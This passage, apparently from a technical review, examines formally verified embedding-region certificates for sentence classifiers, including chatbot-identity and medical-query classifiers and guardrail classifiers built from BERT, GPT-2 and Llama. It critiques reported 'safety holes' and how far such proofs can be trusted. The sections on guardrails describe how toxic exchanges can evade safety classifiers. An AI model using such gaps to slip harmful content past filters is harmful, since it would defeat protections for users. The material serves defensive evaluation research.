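| One box around each sentence and its variants | 1.80% / 50.09% | 47.67% / 28.74% |

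The smallest cubes around medical queries contained 10 of 11,209 test sentences. Boxes around variants did better than the larger cubes on both measures, although the medical boxes had about 200 times the volume.

The generalisability figures count sentences in every box, including boxes the verifier could not verify. For robot questions, 47.67% of the test sentences fell inside boxes, but only 1.80% of the boxes were verified, so most of those sentences had no guarantee. The test sentences were also close to the originals, with only typing errors and small word changes.

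Better verification with Marabou raised the proved share of boxes for robot questions to 11.69% on the same classifier. Training the classifier on the boxes raised the share to 45.12% but lowered accuracy on ordinary test questions by about one percentage point.

Adding the variants to the training data did not help. For medical queries, it lowered the proved share from 61.57% to 38.22%, whereas training on the boxes raised it to 82.24%. One likely reason is that extra sentences correct the classifier only at their own embeddings, while the gradient search also corrects it at points between them.

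For a classifier this small, loose bounds are no longer the main obstacle. Casadio and colleagues contributed 1,080 of their boxes to the annual verification competition, with a limit of 20 seconds per box. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, two tools settled every case, certifying 418 boxes and finding counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a vector that the classifier mislabels, but it may not be the embedding of any sentence.

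### Which sentences the boxes contain

In their final experiments, Casadio and colleagues combined typing errors, word changes and Vicuna's rephrasings. They report 73.47% verifiability and 70.6% generalisability for medical queries, and 21.89% and 21.65% for robot questions.

These generalisability figures seem to come from the same sentences used to build the boxes. The test sets contain 15,530 medical variants and 44,013 robot variants, the same numbers that were generated to build the boxes. A box drawn around a set of variants always contains them, so the share of variants in proved boxes will be close to the share of boxes proved. The figures therefore give little information about new paraphrases.

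The embedding error looks low. At most 3 of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions contained a wrong-class sentence, and none of the 989 medical boxes did. One of the misplaced sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?".

However, this measure covers only variants of sentences that started in the wrong class. It misses rephrasings that change the meaning of a robot question, which lie in that question's box by construction. For example, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity.

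Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings from the robot dataset. One judged that the original label no longer fit 20% of them, and the other judged 24%. If a fifth of rephrasings are mislabeled and each box contains four, about 59% of boxes contain at least one mislabeled sentence. A proof for such a box guarantees the wrong label for at least one sentence. The 59% estimate is rough because the two people often disagreed about which sentences were mislabeled.

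The harm from an error depends on what the classifier is for. A chatbot that occasionally says it is a machine without being asked does little damage. If the certified label were "safe to answer", the same kind of error could let a dangerous message through.

Casadio and colleagues also tried filtering out variants whose embeddings pointed in a direction too different from the original's. The filter removed a third of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions and raised the proved share from 15.92% to 21.89%. But it uses the same encoder as the boxes, so it can't detect paraphrases that the encoder misplaces.

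A larger encoder did not make the boxes easier to prove. With a 2.7-billion-parameter encoder, 24.92% of the boxes for medical queries were proved, compared with over 70% for the 22-million-parameter version of Sentence-BERT. Casadio and colleagues link the lower share to the much larger volume of the boxes in the bigger encoder's space.

### Boxes for guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier screens messages to or from a language model and blocks harmful ones. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three such classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and applied ANTONIO's rotated boxes to them. They ran 10,000 toxic exchanges from a machine-generated dataset through each classifier and recorded the vectors entering its last layer. They then drew a box around these vectors and checked whether the classifier flags every point in it.

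The last layer computes σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid, and flags the exchange if the result is above a threshold τ. Because the sigmoid always increases, the lowest score in a box occurs where w·x + b is lowest. If entry i lies between l_i and u_i, that lowest value is

z_min = b + Σ_i min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i).

The two-dimensional example has weights −1 and 2 and no constant b. For the upright box, the formula gives −3 + 2 = −1, the score at the corner (3, 1). The computation is exact and takes one step per entry, even for a vector from Llama.

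Every configuration failed for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues tried one box around all the vectors and several smaller boxes around clusters, each with two thresholds. One threshold best balanced missed harmful exchanges against false alarms. The other was the lowest score of any harmful exchange in a small test set.

The single boxes were bound to fail because each was built to contain all 10,000 vectors, and some of those exchanges scored below both thresholds. The table shows the lowest score among the 10,000 and the results at the first threshold.

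| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score of a known toxic exchange | Share of 100 toxic test exchanges flagged | Mixture coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100% | 80% |

The last column comes from a probabilistic version of the test. Kezins and colleagues fitted a mixture of one or three normal distributions to the vectors and computed the probability that a random vector from the mixture scores above the threshold. This is easy because w·x + b is itself normally distributed within each component. If component c has weight π_c, and its values of w·x + b have mean m_c and standard deviation s_c, the coverage is

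Σ_c π_c · [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m_c) / s_c)].

For τ = 0.80, the logarithm is about 1.39. A component with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.9 would then have coverage of about 80%.

The coverage is exact for the fitted mixture, but toxic exchanges may not follow that mixture. Llama's threshold equals the lowest score among the 100 toxic test exchanges. If 20% of all toxic exchanges scored below it, the chance that none of those 100 did would be about two in ten billion. The 80% coverage therefore probably reflects a poor fit rather than a fifth of toxic exchanges scoring below the threshold. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues used a simplified mixture that ignores correlations between entries.

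At BERT's lower threshold of 0.13, the reported coverage is 100%, although at least one known toxic exchange scored 0.070. Counting how many of the 10,000 exchanges each classifier flags would estimate the true share to within about one percentage point, without assuming any mixture.

### What the failed boxes establish

Kezins and colleagues call the failures "safety holes" and argue that they show harmful content can bypass the classifiers. Some toxic exchanges did get through, but running the classifiers on known examples was enough to find them. The additional failures found by verification are only vectors, which Kezins and colleagues acknowledge they cannot turn back into prompts. Apart from the known misses, it is therefore unknown whether any text has an embedding at the failing points.

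A real exchange is also extremely unlikely to fall at the worst corner. The standard versions of BERT and GPT-2 use vectors of 768 entries. Suppose these entries vary independently, follow normal distributions and contribute equally to the score. Among 10,000 exchanges, the most extreme value of each entry would typically be almost four standard deviations from its average. The corner combines the worst value of every entry, so its score would be more than 100 standard deviations below the average, and even a very good classifier could fail this test.

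Some boxes also included harmless exchanges. To check how well the boxes represented toxicity, Kezins and colleagues rebuilt them from 9,900 toxic exchanges and tested them on 100 toxic and 100 harmless ones. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the toxic exchanges, but only 56% of the test exchanges inside it were toxic. Even a perfect classifier would fail on that box, because it would correctly leave the harmless exchanges unflagged.

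Llama's single box had the opposite problem and contained only 23% of the unseen toxic exchanges. Clustering raised this to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that Llama's representations of harm are spread over a wide area, but the number of dimensions may explain much of the result.

A new vector is inside the box only if it stays within the range of the earlier vectors in every direction. In any one direction, it has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier vectors. If the directions were independent, about 86% of new vectors would be inside a 768-dimensional box, which is close to GPT-2's 83%, but only 44% would be inside one with Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

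The proof covers only the last layer. An attacker chooses words, and the transformer turns them into a vector that may lie outside every certified box. So even a successful proof would not show that the classifier catches every harmful prompt.

### Testing a certificate with ordinary sentences

The recipient of such a certificate can check much of its value without rerunning the verifier. The most useful test is to encode new paraphrases, preferably written by people or by a different model from the one used to build the regions, and count how many land in proved regions. If 60 of 200 do, the certificate covers about 30% of paraphrases of that kind.

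The same test should include near misses from the wrong class, such as "Do you like robots?". If none of 300 randomly chosen wrong-class sentences lands in a proved region, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all such sentences do. Reading a sample of the paraphrases used to build the regions also helps, because any wrong ones are inside the regions from the start.

The user also needs to know whether the proof starts from the text or from its embedding. If it starts from the embedding, the guarantee applies only to the exact encoder used, and a user must run that encoder to find out whether a sentence is covered. At that point, the user could also run the classifier on the embedding to get the sentence's label. The proof is therefore useful mainly for sentences that nobody has written yet, so the share of new paraphrases that fall in proved regions matters a great deal.

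When a proof fails, the user should look for a sentence that the classifier gets wrong. Any text whose embedding lands in the failing part of the region will do, so the user doesn't need to recover a text from the exact vector that the verifier found. If the encoder has a matching decoder, as SONAR does, the user could decode vectors from that part into candidate sentences, then encode them again to check whether they still land there. A sentence that does is a real failure if its meaning belongs to the class being certified, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

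### Certifying a finite list of paraphrases

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) avoids the embedding gap by certifying only a declared, finite list of paraphrases. It applies this to document search, where a system scores each document by the dot product of its embedding and the query's, both of length 1.

For each query x, the user declares a list of paraphrases and a list of edits that change the meaning, such as a negation or a different name. Let E(x) be the query's embedding and R the greatest distance from E(x) to the embedding of any listed paraphrase. For every document embedding d and every listed paraphrase x′,

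|E(x)·d − E(x′)·d| ≤ ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ R.

Suppose the query scores 0.80 against a document, the system keeps documents that score at least 0.70, and R is 0.08. Every listed paraphrase then scores at least 0.72, so the system keeps the document for all of them. The proof checker Lean verifies the bound, but not that the paraphrases keep the query's meaning, which the certificate lists as an assumption.

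Every vector that this certificate covers comes from a readable sentence, and the encoder needs no bounds because the program runs it on each sentence. But an unlisted paraphrase has no guarantee, even if it differs from a listed one by a single comma. For one document, the program could score every paraphrase directly and get the exact answer. The bound becomes useful with many documents, since the same R works for all of them.

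The two lists also show how well an encoder separates differences in meaning from differences in wording. Koomullil took 209 short questions and used GPT-5 to write 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits of each, then had three other models check them. With one of OpenAI's encoders, only 30% of the questions had every meaning-changing edit farther from the original than every paraphrase. With an open encoder, 20% did. For 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens each, the figures were 100% and 98%.

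Short questions are harder because adding "not" changes only one word, whereas a paraphrase may change nearly every word. OpenAI's encoder separated the paraphrases from the edits for 97% of the short questions when the paraphrases changed only details such as spacing or capital letters and the edits replaced a name. This fell to 45% when the paraphrases were heavily reworded and the edits changed a single attribute, such as a date.

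For about 70% of the short questions, any ball centred on the question and wide enough to contain all the listed paraphrases also contains an edit with a different meaning. A box can sometimes exclude such an edit if it is narrow in the right direction, as the rotated box excluded "Do you like robots?". But many questions about whether a chatbot is human are only a few words long, so regions around them are especially likely to include sentences with different meanings.
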